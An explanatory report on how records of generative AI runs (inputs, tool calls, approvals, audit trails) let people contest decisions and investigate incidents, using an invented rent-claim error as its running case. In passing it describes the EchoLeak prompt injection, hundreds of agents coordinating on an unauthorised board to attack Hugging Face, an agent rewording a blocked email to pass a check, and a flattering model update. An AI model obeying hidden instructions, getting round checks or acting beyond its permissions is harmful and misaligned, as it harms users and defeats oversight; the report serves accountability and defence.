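# Using records of generative AI decisions to contest outcomes and investigate incidents

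## What are records of AI decisions, and who needs them afterwards?

A record of an AI decision is stored material that lets people later work out what an AI system received, produced and did. Generative AI models produce text, images or computer code in response to instructions. Companies and public bodies now use them to answer customers, assess claims, write official reports and operate other software. When a customer disputes the result or the software does damage, most of the people who must deal with the problem afterwards did not see it happen, so they depend on the stored record.

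### What a run leaves behind

Suppose a home insurer passes incoming claims to an AI agent, an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions. A customer writes about a stained ceiling and attaches two photographs. The agent reads the message, looks up her policy in a database, searches the company's guidance on leaks and drafts a letter refusing the claim. An employee clicks "approve". Everything from the customer's message to the sending of the letter is one run, meaning one execution of the system on one task.

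*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), a paper about testing agents, divides a run into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs include text the customer never sees, such as the system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions to the model. Execution is a loop in which the model produces text that may contain a tool call (a request to another program, here the policy database), receives the result and continues from there. Some loops finish after a few calls, while others run for thousands of steps, sometimes with sub-agents that work on parts of the task.

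An organisation can store very little of this or nearly all of it. A log is a time-ordered list of events that software writes automatically while it runs. For the ceiling claim, it might show a database query at 10:02, a reply a second later and a saved letter at 10:03, but not what the reply contained. A transcript holds the full text of the customer's message, the system prompt, the query, the policy wording that came back and the letter. Many models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, as they work towards an answer. Here it might include a line about the stain looking old and the policy excluding gradual damage. The record is everything about the run that someone stored and can later inspect. It can include all of these, as well as the version of the model and the employee's approval.

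Even a full transcript can leave out an important fact. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of an agent that operates a web browser. Its stored snapshots may not show that the user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

People use these words differently. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from the British and American government AI institutes and several other bodies, uses "log" for any record an AI system generates, including transcripts and reasoning. A claimant who asks a company for "the logs" could receive a page of timestamps or the whole conversation, depending on who reads the request.

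### Who comes back to it

The customer with the ceiling needs to know only whether the outcome was right in their case. A real person in a similar position, a woman with severe physical disabilities who needs intensive help with daily activities, spoke at an American workshop on government AI in January 2024. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* describes her difficulty in disputing decisions by the Idaho agency that runs Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, after the agency began using an automated process to assess need.

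A reviewer considers the same question and can change the answer. The reviewer may be a manager, an appeals officer or an ombudsman (an independent official who settles complaints out of court). The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, in *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints*, describes the task as deciding "what the right outcome should be in each case".

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, point out that English judges reviewing a public body's decision generally examine how it was made rather than whether the outcome was right. They check whether the decision-maker considered everything relevant, ignored everything irrelevant and avoided even the appearance of bias. A court that has to assign liability for harm needs different facts.

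The insurer in the example is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on its customers, claimants or staff. Its employees want to know whether the system works as intended, so one refused ceiling claim matters less to them than forty in a month. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), the full report of the same workshop, advises agencies to watch the number and nature of challenges, since a high rate may point to a flaw in the system. Employees also have more routine questions. In an example from *NovaFabric* (2026), a description of software that records agents' runs, an auditor asks a compliance officer which model processed a certain person's data on 15 March.

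Outside investigators come in after an incident, an event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly caused it or went beyond its permissions. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) set investigators three questions: what happened, why it happened, and what changes would prevent it from happening again. None of these questions is about blame. The same is true in aviation, where ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the international rules for investigating aircraft accidents, makes prevention the sole objective of a safety investigation and leaves liability to others.

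These questions require different records from the same run. Suppose the agent retrieved the policy of another customer with the same surname. That is enough for the claimant, because the insurer judged her claim by the wrong document and must look again. She doesn't need to know why the search failed. An investigator does, and needs the search query, the software version, the latest change to the database and a list of the other claims the fault affected. The investigator may finish without finding out whether the policy covered the ceiling.

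### Why a record is not an explanation

A record shows what happened, while an explanation gives an account of why. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes a loan applicant whose lender says it refused her credit because of "insufficient credit history and high debt-to-income ratio". This explanation may satisfy the law, and in Stewart's terms it answers "Why this decision?", but it gives her no means of asking "Was it correct?" She cannot use it to check whether the lender had her data right, test whether a different figure would have changed the result, or compare herself with similar applicants. The lender chose what went into the explanation, and she has nothing to check it against.

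A record also does not replace an explanation. The complete transcript of the ceiling claim shows that the model received two photographs and a policy and then produced a refusal, but it may not show which of them led to that result. Cobbe and colleagues also warn that indiscriminate disclosure can bury the relevant fact, so a claimant who receives ten thousand pages may be no better off than one who receives none. A claimant still needs someone to tell her, in terms she can follow, why she lost and what she would have to present to win.

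A reasoning trace looks like both a record and an explanation, and readers easily mistake one for the other. It is good evidence that the model produced those words at that moment. It is weaker evidence of why the model reached its decision because, as Ezell and colleagues note, the written reasoning does not always match the process that led to the output. Asking the chatbot afterwards why it refused a claim is even less reliable, because the reply is a new output from a new run and would have to be checked against the record of the old one.

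An account of the model's workings also cannot replace a record because many errors arise elsewhere. Landau and colleagues list several. The automated part of a system can misstate the rules of the programme it serves, data about a person can be accurate but irrelevant, and an official can misread an unclear recommendation and make a wrong decision from it. In the last case, even a perfect explanation of the model would not reveal the mistake, but a record of what appeared on the official's screen and what the official then did might.

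### Contestability, flight recorders and reviewability

Lawyers and roboticists recognized the need for records separately. Lawyers discuss it in terms of contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to challenge an outcome and have someone review and correct it. Much of the early discussion concerned the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to human intervention in certain automated decisions. Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, found several weaknesses in that right. It was unclear whether it covered decisions that a human formally made but a machine effectively shaped. People could lack the information they needed to use it, and the human who intervened could introduce new biases. Almada proposed "contestability by design", which requires a means of challenge at every stage of a system's life. In a passage quoted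 in *Designing for Contestation* (2021), Almada says that users and third parties must, at a minimum, be able to "effectively seek human intervention in a given automated decision".

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) observed that American proposals for regulation concentrated on governing whole systems in advance. They argued for adding an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the constitutional principle that the state owes a person notice and a hearing. Any such right requires a record of the decision, even where its advocates say little about one, because a human reviewer without a record can only repeat the machine's answer or guess at a better one.

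The roboticists started from aviation. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal states so that investigators could discover how and why a robot caused an accident. In a blog post of the same title, Winfield (2017) put it more bluntly: without such a device, nobody could investigate robot accidents properly. (The phrase "black box" can mislead newcomers. In aviation it means the recorder. In most writing on AI it means nearly the opposite, a system whose workings nobody can see.)

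Winfield and colleagues later tested the idea in a series of mock accidents. In one, a volunteer wore an upper-body exoskeleton, a powered frame that supports the arms and torso, and others played the witnesses. Volunteer investigators interviewed them all and then compared the testimony with the recorder's data. The recorder's advocates thus treated its data as one source among several. Role-playing can show that the procedure is workable, but it provides little evidence of how a company would behave when facing real liability.

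Cobbe and colleagues combined the two concerns in a concept they call reviewability, which they drew from administrative law rather than aviation. They ask organisations to keep records at every stage, from commissioning a system and building the model to using it for decisions and auditing it. Outsiders can then review a single decision, as a complainant needs, or the whole process, as an investigator needs.

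They insist on recording what actually happened, because daily practice drifts away from the written procedure. The insurer's manual might require an employee to read every refusal before it goes out, but only the record could show that the employee approved sixty of them two seconds apart.

The same paper argues against recording everything, because storage is expensive and a detailed record of decisions about people, many of them vulnerable, endangers their privacy. It recommends recording information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to its audience, whether a regulator, a court or a manager. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because the organisation has to decide what is relevant before anyone knows what the dispute will be about. The paper also warns that an incomplete record can reveal a problem but lead a reviewer to look for its source in the wrong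 place.

### What generative AI changes

Cobbe and colleagues took their examples from credit limits, recruitment and scores that predict reoffending. Such systems usually take a fixed set of facts about a person and return a score or a category, so a reviewer can at least list the facts that went in. Generative systems accept free text, which may come from anyone. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led the underlying model to reveal private information without any action by the user. The public advisories described the flaw but omitted the details that would show how and why the agent complied. To establish that, an investigator would need the email itself, the prompts that the software assembled around it and the outputs that followed, since a log entry showing only that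 the assistant had processed an email would be of little help.

Outputs also vary because generative models commonly choose each word with an element of chance, so the same question can produce different answers. Landau and colleagues treat reproducibility as a condition of contestability, meaning that the same inputs must produce the same outputs at the time of the challenge. Many generative systems cannot meet that condition as stated. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, list further causes of variation, including changes to the documents that a system searches, hidden routing of requests between models, and unannounced updates by the model's developer. *NovaFabric* concludes that running an agent again is "a new experiment, not a reproduction". A reviewer of a generative system may therefore have only the stored output to go on,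 unlike a reviewer of an older scoring system, who could enter the same facts again and get the same score.

Long chains of actions make the decision itself harder to identify. The ceiling claim had one obvious outcome, the refusal, but hundreds of agents acted in the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) cites an independent investigation by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which reported that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face. No single transcript could cover all this activity, and an investigator has to establish which agent passed what to which other agent, and whether any agent could have altered the evidence afterwards.

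The evidence is also often split among several companies. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case in which a financial advisory firm deploys an assistant developed by another company. Over several weeks, the assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause might be poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the firm's document store, hidden instructions in some input, a model update or a weak check on the transaction tool. The firm has the prompts, logs and document store but cannot inspect the model. The developer can inspect it and test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. An outside regulator starts with only the inputs, the outputs and anything else visible externally. It has to ask the two companies for the rest, and there is no standard procedure for getting it. A client who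 lost money starts with even less, probably some chat messages and a bank statement.

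## What must a record contain for a decision to be reconstructed?

A client who has some chat messages and a bank statement can prove a loss but not its cause. The invented case that follows is smaller, which makes it easier to see which stored items would reveal the cause.

A woman applies to her council for help with her rent, under a scheme for people who earn up to £30,000 a year. She sends a payslip showing £1,900 for the month, which comes to £22,800 a year, so she qualifies. The council's AI system treats the £1,900 as weekly pay, calculates a yearly income of £98,800 and recommends refusal. A caseworker approves the recommendation, and the council sends her a refusal letter. She appeals, and a reviewing officer opens the record.

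| Time | Item | Run 2207, case 4471 |
|---|---|---|
| 10:14:03 | Input as the model received it | Text from the scanned payslip: "Pay period: monthly. Gross pay: £1,900.00" |
| 10:14:03 | System instructions | "Work out annual income and compare it with the limit in the guidance." |
| 10:14:03 | Model and configuration | Release 4.1, in use since 2 March |
| 10:14:05 | Retrieved document | Scheme guidance: "Limit £30,000 a year. Multiply monthly pay by 12, weekly pay by 52." |
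| 10:14:08 | Tool call and result | Calculator: 1,900 × 52 = 98,800 |
| 10:14:11 | Output | "Annual income £98,800, above the limit. Recommend refusal." |
| 11:32:49 | Human approval | Caseworker 18 opened the recommendation at 11:32:40 and approved it without edits. No entry for opening the payslip. |
| 11:33:02 | Final action | Refusal letter sent (full text attached) |

The officer can work backwards from the letter, which matches the approval. The approval matches the output, and the output repeats the calculator's figure. The calculator multiplied correctly. The guidance gives the right rule for monthly pay, and the text that reached the model includes the word "monthly". The mistake therefore happened at 10:14:08, when the model requested a multiplication by 52. The caseworker approved the recommendation nine seconds after opening it, apparently without looking at the payslip.

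Suppose instead that the council had kept only a thin log, with the entry "11:33, case 4471, refused". The entry is accurate, but it would be the same if the applicant really earned £98,800. The officer could still ask for the payslip again, redo the sum and grant the claim, so a thin log doesn't always prevent a correction. But she would first have to guess that the refusal was based on income, when it could have been based on savings, residence or a missing form. She would also not know whether the council had refused other monthly-paid applicants in the same way.

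### What each item is for

The record must include the input text that reached the model, not just a copy of the payslip. If the scanning software had dropped the word "monthly", the output could have been the same, but the council would need to fix the scanning software. Without the input text, nobody can tell whether the model received the right facts. Ezell and colleagues therefore want separate logs of every component's inputs and outputs, including those of the scaffolding, which is the code that carries material between the user, the model and its tools.

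The system instructions show whether the organisation itself told the model to do what turned out to be a mistake. An instruction to treat all pay as weekly would have produced the same refusal from a model that worked perfectly. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company attributed this to a change in the system instructions, which would not appear even in a user's complete copy of a conversation.

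The council may have rewritten its guidance by the time of an appeal. The officer needs the wording the system retrieved at the time of the decision, or she can't tell which rule it applied. Some designs store only a hash of the document, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. A hash can confirm which edition the system used, but only if someone has kept that edition.

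From the model's version and configuration, the officer can check who else was affected. If the errors with monthly pay begin on 2 March, when release 4.1 came into use, the council knows which decisions to reopen. The record should also include the model's settings. Ezell and colleagues list the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, and the random seed among the details an investigator needs to re-run the model on the recorded inputs.

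A record of a tool call is useful only if it includes what the model sent to the tool and what the tool returned. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that notes a database query but omits the search terms and the data that came back. In the paper's terms, the log covers the action, but an auditor cannot recover it. If the council's record had said only "calculator used", the officer would not know whether the model had requested the wrong sum or the calculator had given the wrong answer.

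A record also needs the model's output and the final letter as separate items, because people edit drafts and the final text alone cannot show who wrote a faulty sentence. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a clinic where an AI assistant drafts visit notes and doctors correct them. Follow-up of abnormal test results becomes less reliable. To find out whether the assistant contributed, the clinic has to know how often doctors accepted its drafts almost unchanged, which requires both versions.

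An approval entry that reads only "approved" is poor evidence of whether a person exercised any judgement. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes storing who approved, when, and what their screen showed at that moment. Failed steps before the approval can matter too. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the text, and a person approves the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the second email and the approval can't tell an ordinary run from a successful attempt to get round the rules.

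Nian and colleagues also point out that missing entries are easy to misread. The council's record has no entry for opening the payslip. Either the caseworker never opened it, or the software does not log when someone opens a document, and these have very different consequences for the caseworker. Explicit markers for the start and end of each stage might settle such questions, though Nian and colleagues regard the problem as open.

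Timestamps show the order of events, which can determine who was responsible. If the caseworker's approval came after the letter had gone out, it was not a real approval. An identifier has to link all the entries, because they would be spread across the document store, the AI supplier's system, the case-management software and the mail server. Without the run number, the officer cannot be sure that the calculation at 10:14 belongs to this claimant.

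Linking an action to the request behind it is harder when agents pass tasks to one another. Nian and colleagues describe one agent passing a task to another, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service. If the log shows only the final call, nobody can tell who asked for it. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose linking each entry to the one that records the other agent's request.

### Causes outside the run

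These items locate the faulty step, but explaining why the model chose 52 may also require looking at causes from long before the run. Ezell and colleagues offer a framework for this, modelled on methods in aviation and other safety-critical fields that trace an accident through a chain of causes, from the organisation's habits to an individual mistake. They distinguish system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and specify the information an investigator needs to examine each.

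System factors are features of the AI system that stay the same from one use to the next: its training data and feedback, the training methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding. Perhaps the council's supplier trained the model mostly on weekly payslips. The transcript of run 2207 would not show that, so the investigator needs the supplier's documentation and its log of changes to each version. Even these may not be enough to identify the cause. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it excessively flattering. The company had full access to its own system but could say only that several changes that looked beneficial individually "may have played a part" in combination.

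Contextual factors are specific to a particular use of the agent, such as a vague task, a tool failure, or false, missing or hostile information. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that normally looks up a person's orders but gives generic advice whenever a limit on requests blocks the lookup. The investigator needs the user's prompt, any outside material the agent took in, and details of the tools, including their versions, their error messages and their state before and after the agent used them. For an online shopping agent, the state would include the contents of the basket.

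Cognitive errors are flaws that show in the system's behaviour. Ezell and colleagues divide them into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action, and stress that the labels do not imply a human-like mind. In the rent case, the model may have overlooked the word "monthly", or it may have registered the word but applied the wrong rule. In their scheme, the evidence for such errors is the reasoning trace, the outputs and actions, and the timestamps and identifiers attached to them. A reasoning trace might show which error occurred, to the extent that it can be trusted.

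The scheme treats prompts and outside information only as evidence of contextual factors, which is too narrow for a case like this. The tool call shows a multiplication by 52, but an investigator can tell that this was a misreading only by comparing it with the payslip.

One mistake can have causes of all three kinds, each with its own remedy. The supplier could retrain the model, the council could put the pay period in a separate box on the application form, and the software could require confirmation when an applicant to a low-income scheme appears to earn as much as £98,800.

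Ezell and colleagues then separate what an incident report should include from what developers and deployers should keep for investigators, mostly according to how sensitive the information is. A report should name the exact model and system version, link to public documentation, give harmless settings such as the temperature, describe the tools and include redacted or non-sensitive parts of the logs. The organisations should retain the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with timestamps and anonymised identifiers, as well as change logs and details of each tool interaction. They should release these on request, and for a severe incident they may have to let investigators work with the same version of the model in the same environment. How long they must keep these records is a separate legal question.

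For the rent case, the report would say that release 4.1 had treated a monthly wage as a weekly one when working out annual income, and would quote the calculation. The council would keep the payslip and the caseworker's identity until an investigator asked for them.

Nobody has yet shown that the framework leads investigators to the right cause. Ezell and colleagues applied it to the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's assistant, but they had only public information, so they ended with a set of plausible factors and a list of the evidence needed to choose between them. They also concede that most of their recommendations would be voluntary for organisations.

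### Proposals from 2026

Ojewale and colleagues describe an audit trail that begins long before the individual run. It follows a language model from the choice of a base model through further training and testing to deployment and monitoring. It gives human decisions the same standing as technical events. When someone approves a release or waives a safety control, the trail records the person's name, the reason, the scope of the decision and any conditions.

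One paper gives the example of a hypothetical bank whose AI assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank has to find out which version of the assistant was live, which prompt template it used, whether anyone had applied an emergency fix and who had authorised it. In many organisations, according to the paper, that information is scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and email threads.

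Such a trail would help the council establish who let release 4.1 into service and on what evidence, but it might not help the claimant. To protect privacy, Ojewale and colleagues' demonstration software stores hashes of each request and response, with at most a short preview, so "monthly" and "× 52" might not appear anywhere in the trail. Their wider design allows a pointer to fuller logs under stricter access controls, and the reviewing officer would depend entirely on those logs.

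With the software, a small open-source library, programmers can add this kind of logging to common tools in a few lines of code. Ojewale and colleagues call the overhead modest but published no measurement of it, and they did not test whether auditors could use the resulting trail. They acknowledge that a trail establishes the order of events but not their cause.

According to Nian and colleagues, an auditor must be able to determine what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. These are the first five questions on their Auditability Card, a one-page disclosure they want to accompany any agent system. The sixth is what happens when logs are missing or have become detached from the run.

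A record may show that a rule was obeyed, show that it was broken, or leave the question undecidable. One missing field is enough to make it undecidable, however many other events the log holds. Suppose the council requires caseworkers to open the payslip before they refuse a claim. If the software has no field for opening documents, the council can't check any refusal against that rule, even with ten million entries. The practical advice is therefore to write down the rules first and then derive the fields from them.

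Nian and colleagues offer separate pieces of evidence for the card. They scanned six well-known open-source agent projects and got 617 security findings. They treat these as an indirect sign of poor auditability, because the scanner looked for unsafe code and not for missing logs. They also tested Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed entry. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls.

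For cases where the logs have disappeared, researchers tried hiding a statistical signal in each agent's wording. With four to six agents, they could use the signal to attribute between 82 and 87 per cent of the text to the right agent. When they removed every agent's identity, a separate measure of attribution came to between 21 and 25 per cent, compared with at most about 4 per cent for the other methods they tried.

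They built all of these tools themselves and have not fully audited any deployed system. The card they filled in for Aegis had two weak answers. The program captures only part of the chain of delegation, and it has no way to recover if the logs go missing.

*Responsible generation and evaluation of agentic AI* (2026) comes closest to what the reviewing officer needs. It extends the RAIDT framework (responsibility, auditability, interpretability, dependability and traceability) to single runs of an agent. It is intended for an evaluator who did not watch the run and must reconstruct the agent's actions and sources, the safeguards in force at the time and the part that people played in the result.

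The framework specifies a minimum pack of evidence, a scale from 1 to 5 for scoring it and an order in which to read it. It scores the readiness of the evidence separately from the correctness of the decision. The record of the refused rent claim could therefore score highly, because it is good enough to prove that the refusal was wrong. RAIDT's developers have demonstrated the framework in three scenarios, but those demonstrations do not show that reviewers who use it catch more errors.

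Bindschaedler and colleagues built a recorder whose entries each have eight fields: the action the model proposed, the policy checks, the human approval, what ran, what changed as a result, the sources behind it, the versions of the code, and who delegated the task. They tested it on artificial workloads and on real records from a programming agent, but not in a live dispute.

They disagree with Ezell and colleagues about reasoning traces and deliberately leave them out. They argue that traces vary between providers and versions and raise privacy and intellectual-property problems, and that the provider's contract may forbid customers to log them. For the rent claim, the omission would matter little, because the calculator entry shows the error without any reasoning. It would matter more if the model took no intermediate step and simply wrote "refuse", because the trace might then be the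 only clue to why it refused, even if an unreliable one. An organisation that omits traces would do well to make the system state its figures and the rule it applied in its output.

### What recording costs

Cobbe and colleagues worried that recording everything would be expensive and that relevant facts would get lost among the rest. Both worries apply to all these proposals. Researchers have since measured much of the overhead, and it is small. Aegis took a median of 8.3 milliseconds to intercept, check and record a tool call, and 23.1 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, while models typically take between one and thirty seconds to respond.

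Some published figures are smaller still, but many come from prototypes, which can be much faster than real products. Bindschaedler and colleagues report 48 microseconds per event for their prototype. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) describes a way of auditing an agent's tool calls. Writing an audit entry took 39 to 56 microseconds in a test set-up that kept everything in memory, but about 6.3 milliseconds in a real product that wrote to a database. That is more than a hundred times as long, though still too short for a claimant to notice.

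Storage figures depend heavily on what the researchers counted. *CascadeLedger* (2026), a method for auditing services that combine several language models, needs only about 1.2 kilobytes per request, but this excludes the candidate answers, which the system has already stored elsewhere. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) is a better guide for an organisation with no existing records. It found that detailed traces of agents' work averaged 4.6 megabytes per request and reached about 27. Tracing added 0.1 per cent to the response time. A council that handled 100,000 claims a year at the average size would accumulate 460 gigabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary hard disk.

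Careless design can multiply these amounts. *Hearsay* (2026) tested a ledger kept independently of the agent's own record. In principle the ledger needed 1.08 times the space of that record, but in practice it took 2.78 times, because two of the three agents rewrote their entire history file at every step and the ledger saved a copy each time. Saving only the new part of each copy would have removed most of the excess.

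Protecting records against tampering increased storage by 16.9 per cent in *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* (2026). Checking that a record was intact took less than half a millisecond, compared with almost 17 seconds to repeat the run.

The time needed to read a detailed record is a stronger objection to keeping one than the cost of storage, and the best answer is to organize the record into structured fields. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared two ways of finding the relevant entries after an incident. When they searched the log as plain text, only 1.3% of the results were relevant for events involving safety checks, and about 8% for events in which one agent delegated to another. Queries on the dedicated fields returned no irrelevant results. That result is unsurprising, since they had designed the fields with such questions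 in mind and most of the data was artificial. The poor results of the text search are more informative, because an officer with an unstructured log would have to search it the same way.

Fields and identifiers also make it possible to give different readers different amounts of the record. The woman with the payslip needs only the eight rows of the table, which the council can extract from the full record by run number. An investigator looking for a pattern across thousands of claims needs far more, and may have another AI system read the records first. *Insights Generator* (2026) compared five such systems, which read large numbers of agents' transcripts and report what went wrong. The cheapest averaged about $5 and 15 minutes per analysis, and the most expensive about $44 and 48 minutes. These costs are trivial when investigating a serious incident, but too high to incur for every disputed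 rent claim.

None of these measurements includes the loss of privacy for the people described in the record. If the council keeps a full record of inputs, it holds another copy of everyone's payslips, and perhaps of their medical letters. Ojewale and colleagues prefer metadata to raw text for this reason. Nian and colleagues suggest selective recording, redaction and encryption, but admit that they haven't established which would leave enough detail for an audit. The council could remove the woman's name, address and bank details from the stored text without hindering the officer, but if it also removed the line about the pay period, the record would no longer show the error.

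## How does a person use a record to challenge an outcome?

The woman whose rent claim the council refused has a letter, a payslip and a deadline for appealing, but none of the eight rows that show where the sum went wrong. To get the refusal reversed, she must learn that an AI system was involved, obtain the record, find the mistake, put a correction to the council and reach someone who can change the outcome. Stewart lists five ways such a challenge can fail. A person may get no reason, a reason but no evidence to check it against, or evidence but nowhere to take it. The forum may have no standard for deciding who is right, or the person may win and still not get the outcome corrected.

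### From the refusal letter to a corrected decision

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui, 2025) summarises a procedure that Lyons and colleagues proposed in 2021. In this procedure, the organisation makes a decision, notifies the person, tells her that she can contest the decision, explains it, and gives her a way to start a review. The procedure gives her an explanation at the point where she needs the record.

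The first step is notice. Landau and colleagues want people to be told, in terms they can understand and act on, that an automated process decided their case in whole or in part. Without that notice, the woman would assume that a caseworker did the calculation. She would ask for the caseworker's reasons, and the council could accurately reply that caseworker 18 had approved the refusal at 11:32.

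A good letter might make the other steps much easier. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) argues that benefit notices must document how the agency applied the legal criteria. If the council's letter had included the line "annual income £98,800, limit £30,000", she would have seen the mistake as soon as she opened it. The letter should also give every reason for the refusal. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) points out that an applicant who hears only one of three disqualifying reasons may fix it, reapply and be refused again, losing time and benefits.

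If the letter is vague, she has to ask for the record, and it helps to be specific. Her request should give the case number and the date, and ask for the text the model received from her payslip, the guidance it used, any calculations, its recommendation and the details of the human approval. (Whether the council has to comply depends on the law that applies to it.)

Stewart offers some evidence that access matters, from 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025. Challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 resolved cases in which they had at least partial access to the evidence, compared with one of the 11 in which they had none. The quality of the organisation's explanation made no visible difference, and four challengers who had detailed explanations but no access all lost.

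Access alone probably doesn't explain a gap this large. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and judges may order disclosure more readily when a case already looks strong, as Stewart acknowledges. The coding is also a weakness, partly because one person did it alone. In borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and as having none if their claims were general, so "access" partly measures how good the case was. Access also isn't always enough to win. In six cases against online platforms, the challengers had full access and still lost because American law shields platforms from that kind of liability.

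Once she has the record, she needs to look for a mistake in it. Looking for a way to qualify next time is a different aim, which researchers call recourse. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that a challenge concerns a past decision. In the rent case, recourse advice would be that she could qualify by earning £68,800 less. This advice would happen to reveal the error, because she earns only £22,800.

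*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) shows why such explanations usually fall short. A lender might aim to approve anyone whose probability of repaying exceeds a threshold, τ. The correct decision then depends on p(x), the true probability for a person with characteristics x. The lender knows neither p nor x for certain, so it takes a model's estimate, p̂, and the facts on file, x̃, and checks whether p̂(x̃) is greater than τ. The decision can be wrong because the file or the model is wrong. Common explanation methods change the inputs slightly and measure how the output changes. They can expose odd behaviour close to the applicant's case, such as a model that favours people who ask for larger loans, but they can't establish that the model got the applicant's own case wrong.

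Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender to reverse a decision by its own standards:

- facts on file that are wrong, where the right ones would change the result
- further facts about the person that the lender overlooked and that would overturn the decision
- conflicting predictions about her from other models with equally good support

This scheme suits a system that scores a fixed list of facts, but it works less well for run 2207 because the facts on file were right. The false income figure, £98,800, appeared only during the run. A claimant who checked the council's personal data about her before the run would have found nothing to correct. With a generative system, she has to check the intermediate steps too.

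Her appeal can then briefly state that the calculation at 10:14:08 used 52 where the guidance requires 12. She should also be free to add facts that the system never considered. Landau and colleagues give the example of a disability benefit that depends on "medical necessity". The factors in the automated process must not become the only way to prove medical necessity, so an applicant needs the right to present other factors to the reviewer.

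*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) says a credible review requires an impartial reviewer, a deadline and guaranteed access to the record. A company could provide an internal appeals unit, separate from the staff who made the decision, with an ombudsman, tribunal or regulator above it. For the rent claim, the reviewing officer has to start from the payslip, not the recommendation. Running the claim through the same system again wouldn't count as a review, even if the system multiplied by 12 the second time.

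If the officer agrees, the council should pay the benefit from the original date and replace the £98,800 figure in all its records. If the old figure remains in her file, another system may use it to refuse her something else.

The council should then search for other monthly payslips that release 4.1 multiplied by 52. A claimant cannot run that search, and organisations have reasons to avoid it. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 43 real challenges to AI systems and the responses to them. In a dispute over home-care hours in Arkansas, the state made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting a system-wide audit or a change to the algorithm. An organisation can more easily limit its response to individual exceptions when a reviewer can only correct one case at a time.

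### Which part of the record proves which complaint

The rent claim involves one kind of mistake. Other complaints depend on other entries, as these variations on the case show.

| Ground of challenge | Evidence that proves it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | The text the model received, compared with the original document | The scanning software drops the word "monthly" |
| Wrong rule | The retrieved guidance and system instructions, compared with the rule in force that day | The system uses last year's guidance, with a limit of £20,000 |
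| Unsupported output | Tool calls and sources, compared with the output | The guidance requires × 12 and the model requests × 52 |
| Unauthorised promise or action | The words the customer saw, or the action taken, with the permissions and approvals at the time | A chatbot promises to pay her rent arrears |
| Unequal treatment | Outcomes and relevant facts from many comparable cases | Applicants with foreign names lose more often on the same income |
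| Nominal human review | Approval times, screen contents and edits, preferably across many cases | A caseworker approves after nine seconds without opening the payslip |

With any of the first three, she can often show that the outcome itself was wrong. Proving that the review was nominal helps her less. She deserves a proper review if the caseworker never looked at the payslip, but that review could still find that she earns too much. A single nine-second approval is also weak evidence of nominal review, since someone might read one simple claim that fast, though sixty approvals at that speed would be hard to defend.

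Approval records matter most when an organisation insists that a human made the decision. According to Pi and colleagues, the American health insurer UnitedHealth responded to a lawsuit over its algorithm by stressing that the tool only advised human decision-makers. As Stewart argues, if the algorithm's score influenced the human, the organisation must justify the score, and if it did not, the organisation should explain why it uses the system.

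No single record can prove unequal treatment. Run 2207 would look the same whether the system multiplied everyone's monthly pay by 52 or did so only for applicants with foreign names. Someone has to compare many applicants to tell which happened. In 2023 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission obtained a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup, a tutoring company. By Stewart's account, the agency succeeded because it could examine outputs across applicants and show that the hiring software systematically filtered out people over 55. One rejected applicant's file, with a rejection and a date of birth, would not have shown that pattern.

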